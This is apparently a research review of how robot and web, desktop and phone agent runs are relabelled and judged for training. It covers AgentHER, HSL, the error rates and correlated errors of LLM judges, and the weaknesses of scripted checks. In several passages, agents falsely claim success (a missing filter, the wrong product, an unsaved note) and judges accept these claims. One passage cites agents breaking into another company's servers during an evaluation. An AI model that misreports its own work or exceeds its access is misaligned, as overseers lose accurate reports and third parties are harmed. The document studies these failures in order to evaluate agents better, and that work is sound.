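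The labeller used by Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL, has two ways to avoid a bad label. It can output "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object. A second query checks whether each run completed the new instruction, and it can return "unsure", which gives a reward of 0.5. Removing either option made learning less efficient. Some false labels still got through, such as an instruction to pour out a wine bottle's contents, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how common they were.

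They also adapted an older method that imitates the relabelled runs directly. After 20 training steps it succeeded in only 1.5% of attempts, compared with 22.8% for reinforcement learning without relabelling. Unlike the driving robots' runs, these came from a policy that usually failed, so there was less worth copying. Wrong captions probably harm imitation less when the movements are good.

Accurate captions can also differ in usefulness, which a single accuracy figure doesn't measure. In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied what captions described rather than how accurate they were. Captions about physical motion raised the average success rate on 17 kitchen tasks from 44% to 46%, but on one of those tasks, sliding a dishwasher rack, the rate rose from 38% to 75%. Choosing the best type of caption for each task would have given an average of 52%.

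### Choosing which runs to copy

In *VLAW*, the label decides whether the policy imitates a run. A robot arm learned five kinds of task, including stacking blocks, opening a book and drawing a circle. Real attempts are slow, so the researchers trained a video model to predict what the cameras would show after each movement. In each round, the policy made 500 attempts per task in these predicted videos. Another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, used 16 frames of each attempt to label it a success or failure. The policy then imitated the attempts labelled successful, along with successful real runs.

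The researchers had already fine-tuned the judge on real runs with known outcomes, but it still answered "yes" too often when asked for a plain yes or no, so they accepted a "yes" only if its probability was above 0.8. The table compares the two methods on the 40 hand-labelled runs.

| | Yes or no: accepted | Yes or no: rejected | Above 0.8: accepted | Above 0.8: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
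| 22 successes | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 failures | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The threshold cut the false positive rate from 44% to 11% and raised precision from 65% to 83%, but the judge missed 55% of the successes instead of 32%. Huang and colleagues made the same tradeoff with their threshold in games, and it makes sense here because the video model can always generate more runs.

However, forty runs are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. With 2 errors in 18 failures, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%. Precision would also be lower on harder tasks. For example, the original policy drew a complete circle in 22% of attempts. If 500 generated attempts succeeded at that rate and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would accept about 50 successes and 43 failures with the threshold, and about 75 successes and 173 failures without it.

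The judge can also label a generated video correctly when the video itself shows the wrong outcome. When the researchers trained the video model only on expert demonstrations, it showed 11 of 20 failed interactions as successes. After they added the policy's own runs, which included many failures, it did this only once. For generated runs, adding this training data may matter as much as the threshold.

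After two rounds, the policy's average success rate had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only successful real runs. The generated runs were useful despite some false successes. The researchers did not train a policy on the plain yes-or-no verdicts, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the threshold.

*PAVE* (2026) measured how wrong labels affect a robot policy by randomly flipping some of the labels that a critic, a model that evaluates runs, had assigned to the policy's attempts. With 20% flipped, success fell from 87.0% to 82.7% on one benchmark and from 45.2% to 41.1% on another. The human demonstrations in the training data stayed correct, which probably limited the damage. *PAVE* also warns that systematic errors are a different risk, especially in the rare moments when a robot is recovering from a mistake.

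## Failed agent runs given new goals

*VLAW* trained only on attempts that its judge accepted, and projects that train web agents usually discard failed runs too. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) tries to use them. In one example, an agent searches seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap. It has failed its task, but its comparison is complete and correct. *AgentHER* writes a goal that such a run did achieve, then adds the run and its new goal to the training data. This is hindsight relabelling, as in the games, but here two language models are supposed to approve each new goal.

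### From failure to training example

AgentHER first classifies the failure. The supplier run is a constraint violation, and the other types are incomplete runs, wrong results, tool errors, hallucinations and runs that went off topic. At this stage, it also rejects runs with nothing worth saving and gives each remaining run a severity weight from 0 to 1, with higher weights for milder faults. Runs with serious faults, such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning, score below 0.3, and AgentHER drops them.

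GPT-4o-mini then summarises what the agent achieved, using only facts from the run. For the supplier run, it might write that the agent compared seven suppliers and found a lowest price of $52, above the $50 cap (the prices are illustrative).

In the third stage, GPT-4o-mini turns this summary into a new instruction, such as "Compare these seven suppliers and tell me which is cheapest", and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. It receives the original instruction as a guide to style but not the run, so it can't catch a mistake in the summary. If its score reaches a threshold θ of 0.5, a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the new goal alongside the whole run and must also give a score of at least θ. GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to write an acceptable goal.

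The last stage prepares the pairs for supervised learning and for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected examples without a separate reward model. DPO normally compares two answers to one instruction, but AgentHER compares two instructions for one run. The loss is

−w log σ( β [ log(π(τ|g′) / π₀(τ|g′)) − log(π(τ|g) / π₀(τ|g)) ] ),

where g is the original goal, g′ the new one, π the policy, π₀ the policy before training, w the severity weight, β a constant of 0.1 and σ the logistic curve. Training makes the run more likely under the new goal relative to the original one. If the new goal is false, part of this lesson is still right, because the run did fail its original goal.

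A false goal passed every stage in one example that Ding presents as a success. On GitLab, a site for software projects, an agent had to list a user's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, filtered for recent updates and got 8. The other 3 were therefore old, but the agent reported 8 open issues and no old ones. AgentHER's classifier made the same mistake and recorded that no issue matched the request. The new goal was to list all of the user's open issues, with their labels and dates. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen accepted it with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91 because the run had returned 11 issues, although the agent's answer covered only 8. A policy trained on this pair may learn to leave issues out when a user asks for all of them.

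### What the second judge removed

Ding's main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. GPT-3.5-turbo, which Ding chose because it was weak, produced 3,000 failed runs. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, AgentHER accepted new goals for 78.0% of them. With Qwen as a second judge, it accepted new goals for 71.5%, or 2,144 runs.

Three annotators checked 200 of the new goals without seeing the judges' confidences. The share of accepted goals that were false, which Ding calls label noise, was 5.9% with one judge (10 of 169) and 2.9% with two (4 of 137). Assuming that the 137 goals accepted with two judges are all among the 169 accepted with one, the sample breaks down as follows.

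| | Valid goals | False goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by both models | 133 | 4 |
| Accepted by GPT-4o-mini, rejected by Qwen | 26 | 6 |
| Rejected by GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 19 |

Qwen removed 26 valid goals to get rid of 6 false ones. That trade-off is reasonable when failed runs are easy to produce, and some of the rejected runs get another goal on the next attempt. With so few errors, the true noise rate could plausibly be 1% to 7% with two judges and 3% to 11% with one.

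The base rate is also a major reason for the low noise. About 85% of the goals were valid before any filtering, since GPT-4o-mini writes each goal to fit what the run achieved. Together, the two models accepted 78% of valid goals and 14% of false ones. If they judged ordinary success with the same error rates and only 20% of runs succeeded, their precision would be about 59% instead of 97%.

### What the training gained

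Ding collected runs on 612 of the WebArena tasks and tested the trained agents on the other 200. The websites were the same, but no test task had appeared in training. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned agents.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 13.7 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
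| Failed runs with their original goals | 18.0 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| 500 successful runs | 22.3 | 29.9 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 25.6 | 33.4 | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| AgentHER, one judge | 28.7 | 36.9 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| AgentHER, two judges | 29.9 | 37.7 | 26.5 | 24.8 |

Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable routines from successful runs, was the best of the other training methods. On ToolBench, where agents call online services, AgentHER raised success by 7.6 to 11.4 points over training on successful runs alone. The agents learned more than how to handle particular websites, since Qwen2.5-7B also improved on ToolBench after training only on WebArena runs, reaching 66.6% with AgentHER and 57.1% with successful runs alone.

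Most of this gain doesn't depend on the second judge. For Qwen2.5-7B, AgentHER with one judge added 7.9 points to the result for successful runs, and the second judge added another 0.8, or fewer than two tasks out of 200. The second judge helped all four models on both benchmarks, so this small improvement is probably real. Other versions of AgentHER, all for Qwen2.5-7B, show where the rest of the gain came from.

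| | False goals | Test tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs only | – | 17.8% |
| Random goals | not measured | 20.4% |
| New goals, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Two judges | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Two judges, no severity weighting | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Two judges, no DPO | 2.9% | 24.0% |

Relabelling without a confidence threshold accounts for 4.5 of the 8.7 points, and filtering accounts for the other 4.2. Even giving failed runs random goals produced a better result than using successful runs alone, perhaps because any run shows how to operate a website. The comparison with successful runs also favours AgentHER because only AgentHER used DPO. Without DPO, AgentHER leads by 6.2 points.

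Severity weighting accounts for at most 1.4 points of the fall in noise from 5.9% to 2.9%, though Ding credits it with the whole fall. The version without it had 4.3% noise. Removing the weighting still hurt the agent more than removing the second judge did, even though removing the judge left more false goals in the data. The weighting probably helps by dropping badly reasoned runs, whose actions are poor examples even when the goal is true.

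### A goal that skips the second judge

If no attempt satisfies both models, AgentHER's pseudo-code accepts the best goal for which GPT-4o-mini's confidence was between 0.8θ and θ (0.4 and 0.5), without checking that goal with Qwen.

Suppose GPT-4o-mini writes a goal with a confidence of 0.9 and Qwen rejects it. On the next attempt, GPT-4o-mini writes another with a confidence of 0.45. If the third attempt also fails, AgentHER accepts the second goal, although it has a lower confidence and was never checked. This breaks Ding's definition of a valid goal, which requires both models to reach θ.

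The description in the text is even looser, because it would accept any goal with a first confidence of at least 0.8θ. That would include every goal Qwen had rejected, so the second judge would filter out almost nothing. The fall in acceptance suggests that the program follows the pseudo-code. Ding doesn't report how many goals skipped Qwen's check. They may be rare, as GPT-4o-mini's confidences were 0.86 and 0.83 in the two published examples. Sending these goals to Qwen too would fix the problem for about $0.0004 each.

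### How much harm a false pair can do

Ding also offers a theoretical argument that the remaining noise is tolerable. Let p be the precision of the accepted pairs, Δ the gain in success if every pair were valid, and ε a limit on the harm from false pairs, measured on the same scale. The expected gain is then at least

pΔ − (1 − p)ε,

which is positive if ε is less than Δ · p/(1 − p). With two judges, p/(1 − p) is 0.971/0.029, or about 33. With one, it is 0.941/0.059, or about 16. A false pair could therefore do up to 33 times as much harm as a valid pair does good before the training became useless. Given the uncertainty in the noise, the factor could be anywhere from about 13 to 90.

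The experiments allow a rough estimate of the actual harm. If the formula held exactly, the gains with two judges and with no threshold would give 0.971Δ − 0.029ε = 8.7 and 0.85Δ − 0.15ε = 4.5. Solving these gives Δ ≈ 9.7 and ε ≈ 25, so a false pair does about 2.6 times as much harm as a valid one does good. Comparing one judge with two gives a factor of 1.8. On these estimates, relabelling would still help at a precision of around 70%, which fits *CAST*'s good results with flawed captions. The formula fails for random goals, though. Hardly any of those pairs are valid, so it predicts a loss of 17 to 25 points, but Ding measured a gain of 2.6, so the harm from a false pair evidently depends on what is wrong with it.

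Ding states that the argument assumes independent, identically distributed errors, and recurring errors break this assumption. A noise rate of 2.9% means about 62 of the 2,144 goals are false. If these come from 62 unrelated mistakes, valid pairs for similar tasks will outweigh most of them. If all 62 instead resemble the GitLab example and belong to a group of 100 pairs about listing items, precision in that group is 38% and p/(1 − p) is 0.6. Training on those tasks then helps only if a false pair does less harm than a valid pair does good. Agents could get worse at listing items while the average over all tasks barely changes.

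Repeated training could reinforce such a habit. Ding ran two more rounds in which AgentHER relabelled the newly trained agent's own failures. Success rose from 26.5% to 27.9% and then 28.2%, but Ding didn't measure the noise in the later rounds.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Ding argues that GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's judgments are independent because the models have different architectures and training data. Noise was 2.9% with the two models and 4.4% when Qwen filled both roles at different temperatures (settings for how random its output is). That difference is about two pairs in the annotators' sample, so it is weak evidence that using two different models matters.

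Suppose the models accept false goals at rates q₁ and q₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors. The probability that both accept a false goal is

q₁q₂ + ρ √( q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂) ).

If two models each accept 30% of false goals, they will both accept 9% of them if their errors are independent, 17% if the correlation between their errors is 0.4, and 30% if they always make the same errors. In Ding's sample, Qwen accepted 4 of the 10 false goals that GPT-4o-mini had accepted. To measure the correlation, Ding would also need Qwen's verdicts on the 19 false goals that GPT-4o-mini rejected.

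Studies of other tasks have found that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

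Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o-mini and a newer Qwen model, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. With n judges and an average error correlation ρ, the panel provides as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

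independent judges. For Kohli's panel this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Two judges with this correlation are worth 1.4.

Using different model families isn't a reliable remedy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, found a clear benefit, but Kohli found only a small one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found none among six frontier models judging which of two responses was better.

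| | Correlation within a family | Correlation between families | Number of judges | Worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | 6 | 1.9 |

Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between frontier models and small open ones. A weak second judge may therefore catch errors that a strong one would miss. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so using them as a filter would also reject many valid goals.

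*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to AgentHER's case. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B judged phone agents' runs, 439 of which were failures, using five different methods. GPT-5-mini accepted 18 of the failures under at least four of the methods, and Qwen accepted 71. Seventeen failures were in both groups, a correlation of 0.44, whereas independent errors would have produced an overlap of about three. Adding Qwen as a second judge would therefore have caught only one of GPT-5-mini's 18 persistent false positives. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared cases are ambiguous rather than typical of either model, but an ambiguous failure that both models accept still enters the training data. Many of Qwen's errors involved missed constraints or incomplete results, which is a concern for AgentHER because constraint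 violations and incomplete runs make up 63% of its WebArena failures.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, identifies agents' false claims of success as one cause of shared errors. Five models from different families judged customer-service runs. Given one failed run that ended in a false claim of success and another in which the agent admitted failure, the judges rated the run with the false claim as more successful 70% to 82% of the time. This happened with all five models and all five prompts, including one that told the judge to check specific criteria. Asking one judge repeatedly wouldn't remove such an error, and asking a second model may not either.

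### Listing every goal a run achieved

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one labeller and no second judge. In its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), Llama-3.3-70B labels the runs of a much smaller agent, Llama-3.2-1B, while that agent trains.

For ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the labeller's prompt contains six types of goal, such as "put a cool [object] in [receptacle]". The labeller goes through the run step by step, recording where the agent is, what it holds and whether its last action had any effect. It also lists every goal the agent has achieved so far, including those achieved on the way to success. HSL then cuts the run at the step that completed the goal. In AgentHER's GitLab example, cutting the run after the full list appeared would have removed the filter and the wrong summary.

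A second query marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and the policy learns only from the relevant ones. HSL also samples some examples more often than others, using the weight

(n/T)^0.8 · n,

where n is the number of relevant actions and T is the length of the run. A run with 6 relevant actions out of 8 gets a weight of 4.8, one with 6 out of 24 gets 2.0, and one with 2 out of 2 also gets 2.0. The formula favours efficient runs and harder goals, but it doesn't take into account whether the goal is true.

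Li and colleagues checked 200 labels by hand and found 180 correct (90%). In one error, the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge and kept holding it, but the labeller wrote that it had put a cool tomato in the fridge. This mistake could well recur whenever an agent cools something, and the policy would then learn to stop one step too early.

Adding HSL to ALFWorld's own demonstrations of correct play nevertheless raised the agent's success rate in rooms it hadn't seen before from 75.9% to 96.3%, averaged over three training runs. The table shows how much each part contributed when only 800 demonstrations were available.

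| | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| With HSL | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| HSL, learning from all actions | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| HSL, equal weights | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| HSL, only the final goals of failed runs | 79.3% | 67.9% |

When the policy also copied the irrelevant actions, almost all the benefit disappeared, even though the labeller and its error rate were the same. A true goal is therefore not enough if the agent took many irrelevant actions before achieving it. AgentHER keeps each run whole, which may matter less on tasks where failed agents take fewer irrelevant actions.

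HSL also limits how long a false label can affect training. Its buffer holds 100 examples, and each training step adds 18 newly labelled runs, so a false label probably lasts only a few steps, whereas AgentHER keeps its accepted pairs for all later rounds. The demonstrations, which make up 70% of HSL's training objective, also show the correct way to finish tasks such as putting a cooled tomato in the fridge. Li and colleagues didn't train an agent on corrected labels, so how much harm the wrong 10% did is unknown.

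Accurate labels didn't guarantee a large gain. In PlanCraft, a crafting task based on Minecraft, HSL reads the crafted item directly from the game's text, so the label always names the right item. Success rose from 70.0% to 75.1%, and Li and colleagues attribute the small gain to the narrower range of goals. They also warn that open-ended environments may have no fixed list of goals, and that something an agent achieves by accident may be useless to people or even harmful.

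## Success verdicts on long browser, desktop and phone sessions

An agent that shops online or edits a document leaves a record of dozens of screenshots, often with a few sentences of its reasoning at each step. Lù and colleagues measured how often judges correctly decide from such records whether a web agent succeeded.

In the benchmark, four agents attempted 351 tasks, such as buying a product, posting on a forum or updating a work schedule in office software. For each run, an expert recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. The table shows how 12 judges did on the 1,106 runs in the test set. "Text" means the judge read a text outline of the final page, and "image" means it saw a screenshot. The last column is an estimate, based on published success rates that imply about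 295 successful runs.

| Judge | Precision | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, image | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, image | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% |
| AER, caption of the image | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3, text | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
| AER, image | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
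| Qwen2.5-VL, image | 64.5% | 86.1% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini, image | 64.5% | 78.3% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini, text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

AER and NNetNav come from earlier projects. AER runs on GPT-4o here, while NNetNav uses Llama 3.3 to read summaries of how the page changed at each step.

The best judge accepted 13% of failed runs, and failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one, so about 106 of the 351 runs it accepted were failures.

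The errors also distort comparisons between agents. The same GPT-4o judge put the Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate at 31.7%, compared with the experts' 22.3%, but was almost exact for the Llama 3.3 agent (17.5% compared with 17.0%). On WebArena, it ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, although the experts found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded more often (42.3% of runs, compared with 33.3% for the Qwen agent).

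### Newer judges on phone sessions

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models as judges on 931 phone runs (492 successes and 439 failures), covering 289 tasks in 68 apps. They combined five models with six ways of presenting a run to make 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash with screenshots from the whole run, had a precision of 87.6%.

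Much of the apparent improvement over the web judges comes from the phone runs having succeeded more often. Gemini accepted 96% of successes and about 15% of failures. If only 27% of the phone runs had succeeded, as on the web, its precision would have been about 70%, the same as GPT-4o's. Gemini misses far fewer successes than GPT-4o but accepts failures about as often, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

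### How judges go wrong

Some judges accept the agent's own claim of success. In one office task from Lù and colleagues, a user asked an agent to filter a list by a unique ID. The agent failed several times, then wrote that it had succeeded. The GPT-4o judge repeated the claim and accepted the run, although no filter was in place. Another agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and said it was the right one, and the judge again agreed.

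Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, try to prevent such errors by giving their judge a summary of each step that leaves out the agent's plans. The summary still includes the agent's account of the screen, which was wrong in the product example, so the judge can also call up the screenshots. Removing the agent's reasoning altogether can make a judge less accurate. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%.

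Judges also miss details of the task. A user asked a web agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found Cocoa Puffs, put them in the cart and stopped, but the judge stated that the agent had bought them. In a phone task, the user wanted the nearest parking lot. The agent opened one without checking the distance, and several judges accepted the run.

A judge can reject a successful run because it misses a decisive screen in the middle. One phone agent had to create a subfolder in DCIM, the folder where phones keep photos. It created the subfolder and then navigated to another location. The judges rejected the run because they relied on the final screenshot, which no longer showed the new folder.

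Wang and colleagues also classified the causes of the errors that GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL made under at least four of five methods. They found that the two models had opposite weaknesses.

| Error | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Successes rejected** | | | |
| Reliance on the last screen | The new DCIM subfolder | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar end state | "Start chatting", where opening a new conversation was enough | 9 | 4 |
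| Invisible change | Songs added to a queue that the agent never opened | 7 | 1 |
| No confirmation on screen | A profile switched to private | 2 | 1 |
| **Failures accepted** | | | |
| Screen resembles the target | Flights on the right route, but no answer about the cheapest | 8 | 17 |
| Only part of the task done | A note typed but never saved | 5 | 27 |
| Missed condition | The nearest parking lot | 5 | 27 |

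Even an attentive judge would make some of these errors, because the decisive evidence never appeared on a screen. The unsaved note looked finished in the editor, but the file did not exist. Cui and colleagues therefore let their judge operate the device after the agent has finished, for example to look for a file. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the agent completed 55.9% of a set of desktop tasks, while the judge gave the right verdict on 83.1%. The judge also needed fewer steps, 17 on average compared with 28.5, because checking a result, such as an order, is quicker than producing it. Comparing the two percentages slightly overstates the judge's advantage, since a judge that accepted every run would have been right 55.9% of the time.

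### Side effects

A run can be correctly labelled a success even though the agent did something the user would object to. Lù and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that buys several irrelevant products when the user asked for one. Their published rates imply that the experts saw a risk of side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test runs. The GPT-4o judge that read the page as text caught 66 of these, but it flagged about 860 runs in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also with text, flagged about 180 and caught 25 of the 72. The highest Youden's index (true positive rate minus false positive rate) for any judge was about 0.26, and for GPT-4o mini with an image it was close to zero.

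Some judges ignore side effects by design. Wang and colleagues' prompt for phone runs tells the judge to assess the outcome rather than the steps taken, and to disregard later actions unless they undo the result. An agent that finished its task and then sent an unwanted message would pass.

*OSWORLD-PRO* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a real desktop session in which Claude Opus 5 completed every part of a task but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. Irrelevant actions aren't always harmful, but a plain success verdict or a script that checks only the final state would treat this session like an efficient one. As a warning, the paper cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's servers during an evaluation.

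### Last screen, selection or everything

Showing the judge more of the run should help it find evidence from the middle. The phone benchmark compares judges that see different amounts of the run, although their prompts also differ. The error rates below are derived from Wang and colleagues' published results.

| What the judge sees | GPT-5-mini: successes rejected | GPT-5-mini: failures accepted | Qwen2.5-VL: successes rejected | Qwen2.5-VL: failures accepted |
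| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last screen | 38% | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Last screen and a summary of the steps | 25% | 9% | 5% | 27% |
| Up to 48 screens | 5% | 14% | 8% | 22% |
| Every screen | 4% | 15% | 2% | 40% |

When given every screen instead of only the last, both models rejected far fewer successes but accepted about twice as many failures, possibly because a longer record contains more screens that look like success. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 90.6%, while Qwen's fell slightly, from 81.5% to 80.1%. False positives matter most when filtering training data, and even GPT-5-mini had higher precision with the last screen alone (90.5% compared with 87.8%), though it discarded more than a third of the successes.

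The 48-screen limit barely tests how screens are selected, because only 12 of the 931 runs exceeded it. A limit of eight is a better test, since it shortened 62% of the runs. GPT-5-mini judged 89.6% of runs correctly with eight evenly spaced screens and 90.8% with up to 48. Choosing screens where the agent had typed something or switched apps worked no better than even spacing. Showing the model only a few screens therefore loses little accuracy on phone tasks, most of which are short.

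GPT-5-mini's verdicts were 91.2% accurate when it saw 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, and 86.6% accurate when it saw up to 192 at a sixty-fourth, for roughly the same cost. Few runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the lower resolution probably explains most of the drop.

Extra information didn't help on the web either. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, had a precision of 64.5% when given an image of the final page and 62.1% when given both image and text. They suggest that the extra text distracts the judge, though the difference is small.

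### Does length cause errors?

Cui and colleagues argue that a long run dilutes the important evidence, and that a judge working from a fixed record can't go back and inspect a moment more closely. The web benchmark offers some support, because its office tasks include a basic set and a set of longer tasks with several parts. The GPT-4o judge with text accepted 35 of 37 successes on the basic tasks, but only 29 of 52 on the longer ones. It accepted failures at a similar rate on both (2 of 27 and 17 of 296). Longer tasks seem to have made it miss more successes rather than accept more failures. Its precision still fell from 94.6% to 63.0%, because the agents succeeded much less often on the longer tasks.

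*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length more directly, using 148 text logs instead of screen sessions. The logs came from agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs. Experts marked 841 errors, between five and six per log on average. A model then had to locate each error and name its type.

Models located errors less accurately in longer logs. The rank correlation between length and accuracy was −0.51, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as length increased. The linear correlation was −0.38, so a linear relationship with length accounts for only about 14% of the variation in accuracy. Longer logs probably also come from harder tasks, which would produce some of this relationship even if length itself had no effect.

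| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Research questions | Software bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length of a log (tokens, or pieces of words) | 313,000 | 698,000 |
| Location correct | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| Location and type correct | 18.3% | 5.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined result of the eight models tested. Three others, including OpenAI's o3, could not process the software logs, which exceeded their input limits. Almost every model failed to recognise any case where the agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions. More reasoning helped a little. On the research logs, o3's F1 score for identifying error types rose from 0.264 at low effort to 0.296 at high effort.

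### Desktop sessions labelled step by step

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones can process much longer sessions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 305 desktop tasks, which they divided into an average of 9.2 subgoals each. Each subgoal depends on earlier ones, as when an agent must enter data in a spreadsheet before adding a chart. The sessions averaged 55 steps, and the longest had 149.

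Annotators labelled every step, producing 67,264 labels. They recorded which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible in the environment, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. GPT-5.6-Sol then answered the same questions, given the entire session in one request. Claude and Gemini models returned errors when sent requests of this size.

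The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. The last column shows how well a second person's independent labels matched the first person's.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6-Sol | Second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
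| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

Over whole sessions, the judge correctly decided whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the second person's 95.6%. A strong model can therefore track what an agent has finished even in a long session. The judge was much worse at recognising that a subgoal was impossible, for instance because a menu option didn't exist. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of steps and GPT-5.6-Sol in 5.1%. The model's rate was 9.7% with reasoning switched off, so reasoning made it less likely to mark a subgoal as impossible.

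A 5.9% error rate per subgoal can still produce many wrong verdicts on whole tasks. The benchmark's main score counts a task as complete only if the agent completed every feasible subgoal, so one wrong rejection is enough to turn a complete session into a failure. If errors were independent, then at 9.2 subgoals per task the judge would label every subgoal correctly in about 57% of tasks (0.941^9.2), and the second person would do so in 66%. The real figures are probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in difficult tasks.

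The judge's main advantage is its price. Labelling all 305 sessions cost about $250 at maximum reasoning effort, whereas an annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per session. GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller model, cost about $15 and labelled 91.2% of subgoals correctly.

Judging an agent's steps while it is still working is harder, because the later steps aren't available yet. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judges look for errors at each step of customer-service and coding runs, then asked people to check every flagged error. People agreed with the strongest judge on the location of about 88% of its flags, but on both location and explanation for only about 65%. In one coding run, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step as an error. People checked only the flagged errors, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed.

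### What scripts get wrong

Scripts make the opposite mistake of rejecting successful runs. On the web benchmark, the scripts that came with the tasks had a precision of 83.8%, well above any model judge, but accepted only 55.9% of successes. Lù and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to make an offer on a Google Pixel phone. A script that checks for one particular listing will reject an agent that makes an offer on another suitable one.

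| | Scripts | GPT-4o judge, text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes rejected | 44% | 17% |
| Failures accepted | 4% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 86% |
| Precision | 84% | 70% |
| Youden's index | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Scripts and the model judge are almost equally accurate overall. Scripts are better for selecting runs to copy, provided that failed attempts take few resources and the discarded successes can be replaced. The model judge preserves more of the difference between two agents. Neither ranked the agents reliably, though. On both WebArena and the longer office tasks, scripts and the GPT-4o judge gave the Qwen agent a higher success rate than the GPT-4o agent, while the experts rated the GPT-4o agent higher.

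How often scripts mislabel runs depends on the task. On the basic office tasks, they passed 34 of 37 successful runs and no failed ones. On open-ended questions that agents had to research on real websites, they passed only one of eight successful runs. Cui and colleagues make a similar criticism of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks with a handwritten script for each. They argue that such scripts can't accurately assess open-ended tasks or tasks with several valid solutions. Scripts can be accurate on other tasks, though. Wang and colleagues found that the built-in scripts for the AndroidWorld phone tasks agreed with human labels 94.6% of the time, slightly more than their best model judge on those tasks (92.2%).

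### How far people agree

Human labels also contain errors, which limits how accurate any judge can be shown to be. In the phone benchmark, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs, for a kappa of about 0.77. Agreement in the web benchmark was 89.3%.

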